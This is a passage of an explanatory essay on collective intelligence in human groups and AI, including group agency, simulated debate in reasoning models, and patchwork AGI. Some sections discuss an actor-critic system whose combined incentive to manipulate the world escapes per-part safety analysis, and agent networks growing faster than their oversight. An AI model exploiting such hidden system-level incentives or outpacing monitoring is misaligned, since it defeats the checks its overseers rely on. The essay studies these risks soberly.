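With five tasks and a correlation of 0.28, the formula gives 42 percent, almost exactly what Woolley and colleagues found. Their result therefore reflects modest correlations between tasks, and it can't be compared directly with results from fewer tasks. When Barlow and Dennis gave groups three tasks, the largest factor also accounted for 42 percent, but the minimum possible with three tasks is 33 percent. When they added a fourth, more complex task, only half of the correlations were positive, and they rejected the idea of a general factor.

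The second study by Woolley and colleagues tested 152 groups of two to five people on a wider range of tasks. The largest factor accounted for 44 percent of the variation in their scores. This time the final task was to design and build a model house, garage and pool with limited materials under strict rules. Among 63 people who did the task alone, intelligence correlated with results at 0.33. When groups did it, the members' average intelligence was not a significant predictor of results, but *c* was.

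Across the two studies, *c* correlated at 0.15 with the average intelligence of a group's members and at 0.19 with the intelligence of its highest-scoring member. It correlated more strongly, at 0.26, with the members' average score on a test of reading emotions from people's eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had a lower *c*. It was higher in groups with more women, largely because women did better on the emotion test.

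Two features of the design make members' intelligence look less important than it may be. The first study had only 40 groups, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.31 to be statistically significant, and the study could easily have missed a real effect. Woolley and colleagues also assigned people to groups at random. The averages of random groups of three vary only about 58 percent as much as individual scores, which makes an effect of the average harder to detect.

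### Is the factor only the members' own ability?

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and concluded that the evidence for collective intelligence was weak. The general factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. They suggested that even the small correlations between tasks might arise because groups that aren't trying do badly at everything, or because members bring the same individual abilities to each task. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data do not support these explanations, but agreed that researchers need better measures.

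Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta traced the factor to members' intelligence in three studies with 312 people. According to their abstract, reprinted in the blog post *Want a smart team?* (2017), individual IQ accounted for about 80 percent of the differences in group scores. In a statistical model that separated the general factor from performance on particular tests, individual IQ accounted for all of the differences in the general factor. Neither turn-taking nor the number of women raised a group's score. Members who were good at reading emotions tended to have higher IQs, but the skill had no separate effect on the general factor. Bates and Gupta also found a general factor, but they disagree with Woolley and colleagues about where it comes from.

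*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) collected 14 studies of 1,359 groups. Where researchers had tested groups on a further task, *c* had a correlation of 0.26 with the result, or about 7 percent of the variation. In the smaller number of studies that also measured members' IQ, the correlation between average IQ and the result was only 0.06. But three earlier reviews of a much larger literature had put the correlation between members' IQ and group performance at 0.28. So *c* does not clearly predict group performance better than an ordinary intelligence test.

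Rowe and colleagues also found that Woolley and her collaborators reproduced the factor every time they tried, while independent researchers failed partly or completely every time. The correlation between *c* and members' IQ averaged 0.10 in the Woolley group's studies and 0.32 in the independent ones. About 80 percent of the studies were too small to detect the relevant correlations reliably.

The studies probably disagree partly because they used different tasks. Bates and Gupta used tasks similar to those in IQ tests, such as filling in missing letters, and some of these correlated very strongly with one another. One bright member can solve such a problem for the whole group. Woolley and colleagues also used shared typing and planning a shopping trip, where members have to divide the work. A group's score should depend more on its organisation in these shared tasks than in the IQ-style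 ones, where its best members should matter more.

Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor, *c*. How a group worked together predicted *c* best, followed by the members' individual skill and then the group's make-up. This is the largest body of evidence for *c*, but Woolley and Malone co-wrote the paper, so the concern about independent replication remains. The results also do not prove that good collaboration causes high scores, since able people may find it easier to collaborate.

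Even researchers who accept that groups have general abilities disagree about how many there are. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalysed a dataset of the same size and found that the best-fitting model had three components under the general factor: collective memory, attention and reasoning. The model fitted especially well for established groups, whose members had had time to learn to work together. *High-performing teams* reports separate factors for fluid and crystallised ability, which are roughly the abilities to solve new problems and to use acquired knowledge. That study found no significant link between group scores and turn-taking, emotion reading or the share of women, but groups with more conscientious members did moderately better.

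On this evidence, small groups perform somewhat consistently across tasks, but it is uncertain how much of that consistency their members' abilities explain. If *c* mostly reflects those abilities, the best way to improve a group of AI agents is to train a better model, but if it depends mainly on how members work together, better organisation could raise performance without one. Groups of two to six people who meet for a few hours are a poor guide to how well teams of AI agents perform, which researchers can measure directly.

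### A judgement that no member holds

A group may be good at many tasks without having any views of its own. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group is an agent in its own right if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) summarises their argument as implying that a group can meet these conditions even if its members don't share beliefs or desires.

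When a group votes, its judgements can differ from those of its members. Suppose three engineers have to decide whether to close a bridge. They agree that they should close it if a crack is growing and the cracked beam carries traffic. Each reasons correctly from their own view of the facts.

| | The crack is growing | The beam carries traffic | Close the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
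| Engineer B | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each row is consistent except the last. Most of the engineers believe the crack is growing, most believe the beam carries traffic, and most want to keep the bridge open. If they settled each question by majority vote, their report would state both reasons for closing the bridge and then recommend keeping it open.

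To avoid contradicting itself, the group has to let one vote override another. It could vote only on the two facts and accept what follows, but then it would close the bridge even though two of its three members disagree. Or it could vote only on the closure and give no reasons. That satisfies the majority, but leaves the group with no agreed reasoning when someone asks it to explain the decision or apply the same reasoning to another bridge.

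Engineer A agrees with closing the bridge in this example, but adding a third premise can produce a group judgement that no member holds. Suppose closure also requires that repairs will take more than a week, and each engineer accepts a different two of the three premises. Each premise then passes by two votes to one, so the group concludes that the bridge should close, even though every engineer rejects one premise and therefore thinks the bridge should stay open.

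Anyone who knew all the individual votes and the voting rule could work out what the group would decide. But asking members only about the bridge would not be enough to predict the group's decision on it. It is more useful to know what the group has already accepted and how it makes decisions.

A member can also undo the effect by voting dishonestly. In the example with two premises, engineer B could keep the bridge open by falsely voting that the crack is not growing, since that premise would then fail by two votes to one. A group has stable judgements of its own only if its members follow the procedure even when they dislike the result. The members must also disagree about the premises. Three copies of an AI model could produce the split if they had read different documents, but not if they reached the same conclusion on every premise.

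### When one agent is an accurate model of many

The voting example concerns what a group believes, whereas Jørgensen and colleagues ask when it makes sense to treat a group as acting toward a goal. They call a group a collective agent if someone can successfully predict its joint behaviour by assuming that it is one rational agent pursuing a goal, whatever its members intend. They distinguish collective agency from collective intelligence, which is how well a group solves problems.

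Their method starts with a detailed model in which each member makes its own decisions and has its own payoff. A simpler model replaces the members with a single decision-maker. The researcher then specifies how quantities in the detailed model, and changes to that model, translate into the simple one. For instance, a tax that changes each citizen's preferences might correspond to a change in the country's goals. The simple model is valid if both models give the same results after every change that the translation covers. It therefore has to predict what the group would do if circumstances changed, as well as match its past behaviour.

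The single decision-maker must also respond rationally to some goal in every situation. Even a stone could meet this condition, if its goal were one it achieves equally well whatever happens, so Jørgensen and colleagues add that a non-trivial agent must change how it behaves in at least some circumstances. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a group of parts with fixed rules cannot amount to such an agent. A simple thermostat keeps following the same rule if someone rewires the heater so that "on" cools the room, and connecting many such devices doesn't create something that would detect the change and adapt.

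The main example comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. An "actor-critic" system has two parts. The critic's objective is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part's objective is to maximise the actual reward.

Suppose that action 0 leads to a good state 20 percent of the time and action 1 does so 70 percent of the time. The chance of a reward is 90 percent in the good state and 10 percent in the bad one. An accurate critic calculates the expected rewards:

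Action 0: (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.26

Action 1: (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.66

The actor chooses action 1. If someone swaps the rewards of the two states, the critic's predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0. In both cases the pair does what a single agent trying to maximise reward would do, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities. This matters for safety because a developer who applied a standard analysis to each part separately would find no incentive to manipulate the state of the world, even though the system as a whole has one.

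A shared goal does not guarantee that a group will act as one agent. In another of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff. They get 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they choose differently. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 for each. But if two separate agents have settled on 0, neither can do better by switching alone, so they may stay there. To act as one agent, even two copies of an AI with the same final goal also need a way to coordinate, or a way of reasoning that takes into account how the other will respond.

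Jørgensen and colleagues then tested how far different voting systems turn a population into an agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict each country's new pollution level by treating the country as one agent. They compared the errors in these predictions with the errors from predicting no change.

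| Voting system | How the country decides | Error when treating countries as agents | Error when predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Payments encourage honest answers, then the country maximises total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | The country takes the middle preference | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | One citizen, chosen at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

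Treating countries as agents was bound to work under the first system, because adding up the citizens' payoffs gives a formula of the same form as the country's. The median result is more informative, since nothing guaranteed that one agent would be a good approximation. Under the random dictator, treating countries as agents did worse than assuming no change. Whether the same citizens look like a single agent can therefore depend on the rule that combines their choices.

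The simulation is a proof of concept in which citizens have simple preferences and always reach a stable outcome. Real AI agents may keep changing their strategies in response to one another, which the framework does not yet describe well. A company or a network of AI agents could also face far more circumstances than anyone can test. Still, the framework makes collective agency a matter of degree that researchers can measure, and it gives them a reason to look for system-level goals even after checking each agent.

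### Debate inside a single model

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Junsol Kim, Shiyang Lai and colleagues at Google and the University of Chicago propose that such models reason well because they simulate a group. The team compared models on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions. Two of the co-authors, James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, also wrote an essay with Benjamin Bratton in favour of the distributed view.

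The most useful comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which are the same size and come from the same base model, but DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to make R1 a reasoning model. Kim and colleagues made a similar comparison between two smaller models, QwQ-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for signs of conversation in each chain of reasoning. The table gives the difference in how often each sign appeared, in percentage points, adjusted for the problem and the length of the reasoning.

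| Sign of conversation | R1 compared with V3 | QwQ compared with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question and then answering it | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Shifting to another perspective | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Reconciling conflicting views | +19.1 | +34.4 |
| Asking for information, opinions or suggestions | +18.9 | +20.0 |
| Disagreement, antagonism or tension | +16.2 | +45.0 |
| Agreement, solidarity or release of tension | +27.8 | +31.2 |

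On one chemistry problem, R1 corrected itself about which molecule was involved and considered and dismissed another possible reaction. V3 reasoned straight through without correcting itself and reached a wrong answer. R1 showed more of these signs on harder problems. Ordinary models showed few of them at any size, so a larger model does not automatically reason this way.

These comparisons show that conversational reasoning and better performance occur together. To test whether one causes the other, Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of a smaller model that had learned from R1's outputs. They found a pattern of activity associated, mostly in conversations, with words like "Oh!" that express surprise or realisation. They then strengthened or weakened this pattern while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, each of which required combining given numbers to reach a target.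 For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent and increased all four measured conversational behaviours. Weakening it suppressed those behaviours but lowered accuracy only to 23.8 percent, which suggests that the model did not depend much on conversation for the puzzles it could already solve. Changing a random conversational pattern improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than changing a random non-conversational one, so most of the gain came from something specific to the pattern for surprise.

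The final experiments used reinforcement learning on two small models, each with about three billion weights. Kim and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-3B for correct answers and proper formatting, but not for conversation. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy on the puzzles rose from near zero to about 58 percent. Its output also came to include more self-directed questions and more disagreement, but rarely a reconciliation of the competing views.

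They then trained some models on examples of dialogue before the reinforcement learning, and others on single-voice solutions to the same problems. After 40 steps, the Qwen model trained on dialogue reached 38 percent accuracy, compared with 28 percent for the one trained on single-voice solutions. For Llama-3.2-3B, the scores were 40 and 18 percent after 150 steps. However, a Qwen model trained on neither kind of example eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogue, so for Qwen, dialogue sped up learning without clearly raising the accuracy it could reach.

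### How far the model resembles a group

Much of the evidence depends on how the AI judge labelled the text. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of a human rater, but the definitions favour a social reading. A phrase such as "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict between perspectives, although a person checking a sum alone might say the same thing. Kim and colleagues also tested whether the judge could count the speakers in 1,196 human debates, and its estimates tracked the true numbers closely. But each debate had between two and eight speakers, so the test could not show whether the judge would count a single speaker who changes their mind as one person.

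Conversation may also be just the form the model's checking takes. Strengthening the pattern for surprise made the model verify its results almost six more times per problem, abandon failed approaches more often, and set intermediate goals more often. In a puzzle that rewards trying many combinations, more checking could explain much of the improvement. Kim and colleagues estimate that these strategies account for only part of the improvement, but their estimate relies on a statistical model and on the AI judge's counts. The dialogue examples in the training experiment may similarly have taught the small models to notice mistakes and try again. A fairer comparison would use monologues with as many checks and changes of approach as the dialogues.

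Even if the simulated debate is what helps, every voice in it comes from the same weights and has access to the same text. People in a debate can bring facts that the others have never learned, but a simulated physicist and a simulated critic can draw only on what one model already contains. They may correct a careless step, but they share the flaws in the model's weights, as separate instances of one model do. The reinforcement learning also rewarded the answer as a whole, so there is no reason to think that each voice has a goal of its own. The system is therefore one rather than a group, whether we count models, running instances or goals.

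Kim and colleagues leave open whether the reasoning is a simulated group or one mind imagining a group. Their practical suggestion, to design AI reasoning using what researchers know about successful human teams, depends little on the answer. The answer matters more to the dispute about how general AI will arrive. Katja Grace, defending a single fast mind, assumed that it could approach a problem in different ways at different times, as the members of a group do. R1's reasoning suggests that one model can do this to some extent, and Qwen-2.5-3B began to do so when the researchers rewarded it almost entirely for correct answers. A developer may therefore get some of the benefits of a group from a single model, but not the benefit of members who know different things.

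## Why do some researchers expect general AI to arrive as a society of systems?

Several groups of researchers expect general AI to require many systems, even though a single model can get some of the benefits of a group by simulating a debate. The engineer Eric Drexler argues from how developers build AI. A team at Google DeepMind argues from the cost of AI and the limits of its skills, while James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argue from the history of intelligence. Another group also emphasizes society, comparing large language models to libraries and markets, but this comparison contradicts much of what the DeepMind team and Evans's group predict.

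### General capability without a general agent

Writers on superintelligence usually imagine a rational agent with a goal, modelled on an idealised human decision-maker. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, looks instead at how people produce AI systems and what those systems do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems come from research and development.
2. Research and development consists of tasks, such as collecting data, training a model and testing it.
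3. AI systems perform tasks, and they will come to automate human tasks in general, including the tasks of AI research.
4. AI will therefore speed up the development of more AI.

Some researchers conclude that AI development will be able to supply a service for any task people need, and that this ability amounts to general intelligence even if no single system is general.

Drexler calls the result Comprehensive AI Services. In a talk at EA Global (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" conveys the same breadth as "general" in AGI, without implying an agent. For example, a historian might want to transcribe tax records in a medieval handwriting that no existing system can read. One service would collect samples, another would train a model on them, and a third would test it, producing a new transcription service. None of these services needs a goal beyond its own job. Together they are general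 because they can produce new services on demand.

Drexler's model includes agents as products that people buy for particular purposes. It also includes recursive self-improvement, but of the technology as a whole, whereas I. J. Good imagined one machine designing its successor.

Drexler's slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), call the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", so it is both a forecast and advice. The advice could be good even if the forecast is wrong, because developers might be able to build everything from bounded services but choose not to.

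The forecast also assumes that developers can automate research by automating its tasks. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, reports that, per researcher, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models process) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Automated activity can evidently increase far more than the pace of research does.

### Patchwork AGI

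Drexler describes services that people develop deliberately. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, are more concerned that general capability could appear without anyone planning it. They cite Drexler as a forerunner and call their own version the patchwork AGI hypothesis:

1. AI agents have uneven skills and different tools, so one agent can often do what another can't.
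2. Cheap specialists are good enough for most work, so businesses will use many kinds of agent.
3. Agents can find one another, hand over tasks and combine the results.

**Conclusion:** A network of agents may become able to do the full range of human cognitive work before any single agent can.

Tomašev and colleagues point out that models' skills were uneven: they could answer PhD-level questions but still made embarrassing mistakes on easier ones. In 2025 most models also failed at software tasks that would take a person more than about three hours. Models have improved quickly since, but the hypothesis only requires that individual agents still have important gaps when the network becomes general. Developers also create specialists through scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and controls how it works. Scaffolding designed for legal research, for instance, may make an agent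 better at law and worse at everything else.

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the idea with a financial report that no agent in the network can produce alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, splits up the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts the figures from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to analyse them.

Suppose C finds that revenue rose from $400 million to $460 million and net income from $40 million to $41.4 million. D calculates that revenue grew 15 percent but net income only 3.5 percent, so the profit margin fell from 10 to 9 percent. B finds news of rising material costs, and A combines everything into a report that explains why net income grew more slowly than revenue.

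For this to happen across a whole economy, agents from different companies need shared communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to one another. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general capability will come later, but if it becomes almost free, the network could grow faster than the safety measures around it. Imas, Koh and Legg similarly argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026) that economic transformation depends on agents' coordination crossing certain thresholds, which tests of agents working alone miss.

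A network of agents could become a patchwork AGI gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, if someone introduces an orchestrator that is much better at matching tasks to agents. The network might not need an orchestrator, since agents could buy the skills they lack from one another.

A developer can test a single system for general intelligence, but nobody would be in charge of testing the network. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose a criterion for recognising patchwork AGI. The network must routinely solve tasks that none of its agents can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. They suggest monitoring three things:

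- the hardest tasks that the most capable groups of agents can complete
- how often new combinations of agents produce new kinds of ability
- whether stable clusters of agents form that exchange large amounts of information and act as lasting "intelligence cores"

If capability grows continuously, there may be no threshold to detect, so they also recommend tracking how fast it is growing.

The criterion is hard to apply because an agent may fail a task for lack of resources rather than ability. Agent D, for example, may be unable to write the financial report only because it has no search tool. A fair test would give each agent the same tools and computing budget as the whole network. If one member became generally intelligent and could do everything alone, the network would, oddly, no longer qualify as patchwork AGI, although it would be more capable than before.

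Including people in the network also makes the test harder to apply, because a network that can call on human experts can already do almost anything. Tomašev and colleagues would still count such a network as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if the people did only narrow tasks or physical work while the agents set the objectives and coordinated the effort.

### Generalists against specialists

Both arguments hold only if groups of limited systems can compete with general ones, and the history of language models suggests that they often can't. In the mid-2010s, companies built separate systems for translating, summarising and answering questions. One large language model now does all of these and also writes code. In 2023 Bloomberg announced a model trained on a large archive of financial documents. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues found that GPT-4, which OpenAI had not built for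 finance, did better than Bloomberg's model on most of the financial tasks they compared.

A general agent with a search tool could write the whole financial report alone, without losing information in handoffs between agents. Suppose a footnote in the company's filing explains that most of the 15 percent growth came from buying a competitor. C leaves out the footnote because A asked only for figures. D calculates the growth correctly, and A then wrongly reports that customers are buying more of the company's products, even though no agent made a mistake in its own task.

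The writer Gwern Branwen made a related argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A "tool AI" only answers questions and leaves people to act on the answers, while an "agent AI" acts on its own. Gwern argued that agents would outcompete tools commercially because they don't have to wait for a person. They should also become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to learn from, which software to use and how long to work on a problem. This is a strong objection to services that only give advice, but it is weaker against Drexler, whose services can include agents with limited jobs.

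In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo called Drexler's ideas important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. He later compared collectives with single systems and judged single systems more efficient.

Some examples that writers use to support distributed AI fit the single-system view equally well. Bank Underground's *The gathering swarm* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, mentions groups of agents that manage logistics, trade in markets and control traffic signals, as well as AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II. DeepMind trained AlphaStar with a league of agents, some of which specialised in exposing the others' weaknesses, but a single trained network played each match. The other examples each concern one kind of problem, so they don't show that a group of agents can become general.

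Supporters of specialists reply that generality is expensive. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the most capable model costs too much for most tasks, and that a specialist might remain slightly cheaper even if its price fell a long way. Imagine a company that handles 10,000 requests a day. A frontier model costs 50 cents per request, so using it for everything costs $5,000. A specialist can handle nine requests in ten for 5 cents each, and a router charges 1 cent to decide where each request should go. The daily cost is then:

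(9,000 × $0.05) + (1,000 × $0.50) + (10,000 × $0.01) = $1,050

The company saves $3,950 a day. But if each additional mistake costs $10 to correct, 395 such mistakes a day, or about 4 percent of all requests, would cancel the saving. Specialists are therefore most attractive for routine work where errors are rare or cheap to fix.

Even in this example, the company sends its hardest requests to the general model. Cost explains why cheap specialists might work alongside a general model, but not why a network would become general before any of its members did. Whether that happens depends on how long the best individual models have serious gaps in their abilities, and on whether other agents can fill those gaps.

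Prices could still affect who controls AI. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) expect the economy to be less centralised if small, cheap models can do much of what large ones do than if large models remain decisively better.

### Hayek and dispersed knowledge

Tomašev and colleagues also appeal to an idea associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek. In 1945 Hayek argued that central planners cannot run an economy well, because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people and much of it concerns particular places and moments. Prices let people respond to one another's knowledge without sharing it. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer because a source of supply has disappeared or someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, and manufacturers use less tin without needing to know which happened.

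An AI agent in a shop can see what customers asked for this morning. Frontier models can't learn this from their training, because developers retrain them infrequently. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that a decentralised economy of agents would discover and meet people's needs far more efficiently than any centralised model. On this view, they write, AGI is a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

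Hayek's argument is a good reason to let many agents make decisions using local information. It isn't a reason to have many models, because ten thousand shops could each give their own records to an instance of the same model. It also isn't a reason to make the agents narrow, since the manufacturers who used less tin in his example were all generally intelligent.

AI might also make knowledge easier to centralise. Farrell and Shalizi think language models could do a remarkable amount to connect information scattered across a large organisation. In their example, papers in a government field office in Nebraska become valuable when combined with statistics from Florida and national data from the suburbs of Washington. Tomašev and colleagues say one advantage of AI networks is that a coordinating agent could communicate directly with every other agent, which would also help a central planner.

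However, documents that a model can read may still be false. China's leaders have rewarded provincial officials for economic growth, and officials have manipulated the figures in response. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar contests between leaders and officials to continue if leaders rely on reports written by language models. They also argue that statistical models do worst in rare or new situations. A human official can use an unusual case to refine how a policy applies, while a program may put it in an existing category with misplaced confidence. Local agents would share this weakness if they ran on the same models, so it is a better reason to keep people involved than to replace one AI with many.

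### Past leaps in intelligence

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, rely on history rather than economics. Their essay, published in *Science*, describes the idea of a single mind that raises itself to godlike intelligence as "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". The argument has three main premises, of which they state the last only as a condition:

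1. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, not from better individual minds.
2. Language models and AI agents continue this process, because they learn from the record of human society and work by exchanging ideas.
3. AI will develop in the same way as earlier leaps did.

**Conclusion:** The next leap will come from societies of people and AI systems.

Evans and colleagues give examples of earlier leaps in intelligence, beginning with primates, whose intelligence grew with the size of their social groups. Language then let people accumulate knowledge over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored it in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who recorded grain did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, so the accounting system was in effect more intelligent than the scribe. Evans and colleagues expect the next system to involve eight billion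 people and eventually trillions of AI agents. They compare its growth to that of a city, and want researchers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves.

A later essay from the DeepMind Institute extends the series of social transitions back to the first multicellular life. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) propose that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. According to Neely's *Agent networks* (2026), they describe an agent as a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools. They expect the intelligence of such networks to lie mostly in the rules, procedures and feedback that connect the parts, and argue that a well-organised set of models can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter.

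The claim that earlier leaps did not involve better individual minds is too strong. Even the anthropologists who emphasise culture most think that larger brains and richer culture each helped the other develop. Evans and colleagues also cite Kim's experiments on simulated debate as proof that conversation explains why reasoning models are more accurate, but more frequent checking could account for part of the gain.

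Even if the next leap in AI comes from agents working together, control over them may not be distributed. Evans and colleagues imagine an agent that meets a hard problem, copies itself, gives each copy a subtask and recombines the results. Each copy can do the same when it gets stuck. A million instances of one model could work this way, all owned by one company and pursuing one goal, which would make them a single system in every respect except their number.

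Not all Google DeepMind researchers treat better coordination between agents as the main route. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists it as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger models with more data, new technical approaches and recursive self-improvement.

### Large models as libraries and markets

Evans had earlier co-written a paper that rejects the whole idea of language models as minds. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue as follows:

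1. Intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and form new goals.
2. Large models summarise and recombine information that people have produced, and do not have those abilities.
3. Libraries, markets and bureaucracies also store, summarise or reorganise people's knowledge, and they are not intelligent agents either.

**Conclusion:** Large models belong in the same category as libraries and markets, and making them bigger will not turn them into intelligent agents.

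Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the work of thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers. The model condenses that work much as a price condenses the decisions of many buyers and sellers into one number, and both leave out most of the detail.

Farrell and Shalizi emphasise that such summaries also affect who has power. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect every load, which made a national market possible. But the owners of grain elevators could mix poorer grain with just enough good grain to reach a higher grade, and farmers felt cheated by a system whose unfairness was hard to explain. By analogy, a language model could change society profoundly without having any aims of its own.

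Farrell and Shalizi's view conflicts with the patchwork hypothesis. Tomašev and colleagues, citing List and Pettit's theory of group agency, think a group of AI agents could become a coherent entity with beliefs and motives that differ from those of its members. Farrell and Shalizi deny that markets, bureaucracies or current AI systems have anything that can reasonably be called intentions, and they consider it a category error to see large models as developing into self-motivated agents. They also disagree with Evans and colleagues, who write of billions of interacting minds, most of them non-biological. Both sides agree that language models contain a compressed record of human culture, but Evans and colleagues infer that the models are social minds, while Farrell and Shalizi infer that they are a new way for people to use what other people have written.

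AI agents are hard to fit into the comparison with libraries, because a library does not act. Farrell (2026), in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, explains them by comparing language models to singers of oral epics, who learn characters, phrases and stock situations and perform a story afresh from these instead of memorising thousands of lines. An agent connects a language model to ordinary software called a harness. The model writes an instruction, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model continues from there. Farrell thinks this explains how agents can prove theorems or break into computer systems.

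This is a plausible account of how agents work, but it removes part of the contrast drawn in 2025. An agent that acts, observes the result and tries something else responds to a changing world, at least while working on a task. The 2025 paper also says that large models are least accurate in entirely novel situations. But by October 2026 OpenAI had used a large group of agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check each proof, so Farrell and Shalizi may still be right about novel problems in government, where answers are harder to check.

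Large models also may not need to be minds for general AI to arrive. AGI is usually defined by the work a system can do, so a system could qualify without having beliefs or goals in the human sense. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues themselves suggest building "society-like" arrangements in which different models debate one another and produce new combinations of ideas. If such an arrangement could do the full range of human cognitive work and no model in it could do so alone, it would be a patchwork AGI, even if each model were more like a library than a mind.

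## Does the argument from human culture carry over to machines?

Human intelligence depends heavily on culture, but we can infer the same of machines only if they share the limits that make people depend on one another. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that every intelligent system depends on its surroundings. He wrote that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and other people. In his view, a clever person who grew up in the jungle would be a "hairless ape", and an AI with a superhuman brain would probably achieve no more in today's world than a clever person does. He concluded that no single AI could design a better one by itself, because developing AI takes a whole civilisation.

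Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who coined the term "seed AI" for a self-improving system in 1998, answered nine days later in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Part of the dispute was about whether general intelligence exists at all. Chollet cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems, and concluded that intelligence is always specialised. Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains patterns, so some methods work in far more situations than others. One of his examples is Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the chance of heads on the next toss as:

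(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 151/227, or about 67 percent. A program that always gives heads a 73 percent chance does well only with coins that have about that bias, whereas Laplace's rule can learn the bias of any coin. If the tosses keep repeating the pattern heads, tails, tails, a person can also notice this, but Laplace's rule would never detect it. By the same standard, a machine could be more general than a person without being best at everything.

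Chollet also pointed to children who grow up without human company and never acquire human abilities. Yudkowsky compared them to people who grow up without light. The part of the brain that handles vision needs light in childhood to develop properly, but the light doesn't contain the ability to see. Human children have nearly always grown up among people, so natural selection did not favor a brain that could develop without them. An engineer might still be able to build one, in which case the dependence on society would be a result of human evolution rather than a requirement of intelligence.

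Developments since then have favoured Yudkowsky on generality and Chollet on the importance of human culture. Chollet described the AI of 2017 as extremely specialised, but a single model can now write software, summarise contracts and prove theorems. These versatile models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, however, whereas Yudkowsky had suggested that an "AGI Zero" might surpass human reasoning without learning from people first.

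### Why chimpanzees have no civilisation

Chimpanzees live in groups and learn from one another, but they have not built anything like a civilisation. Their ancestors separated from ours only a few million years ago, so a modest change in individual brains seems to have made an enormous difference. If so, a modest improvement in one AI system might also make an enormous difference.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, drew a related argument from the fossil record. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains were apparently not becoming exponentially harder to produce. People then invented farming, science and computers, but could not use these advances to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its advances to increase both its size and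 its speed, so Yudkowsky expected it to improve much faster than humanity has.

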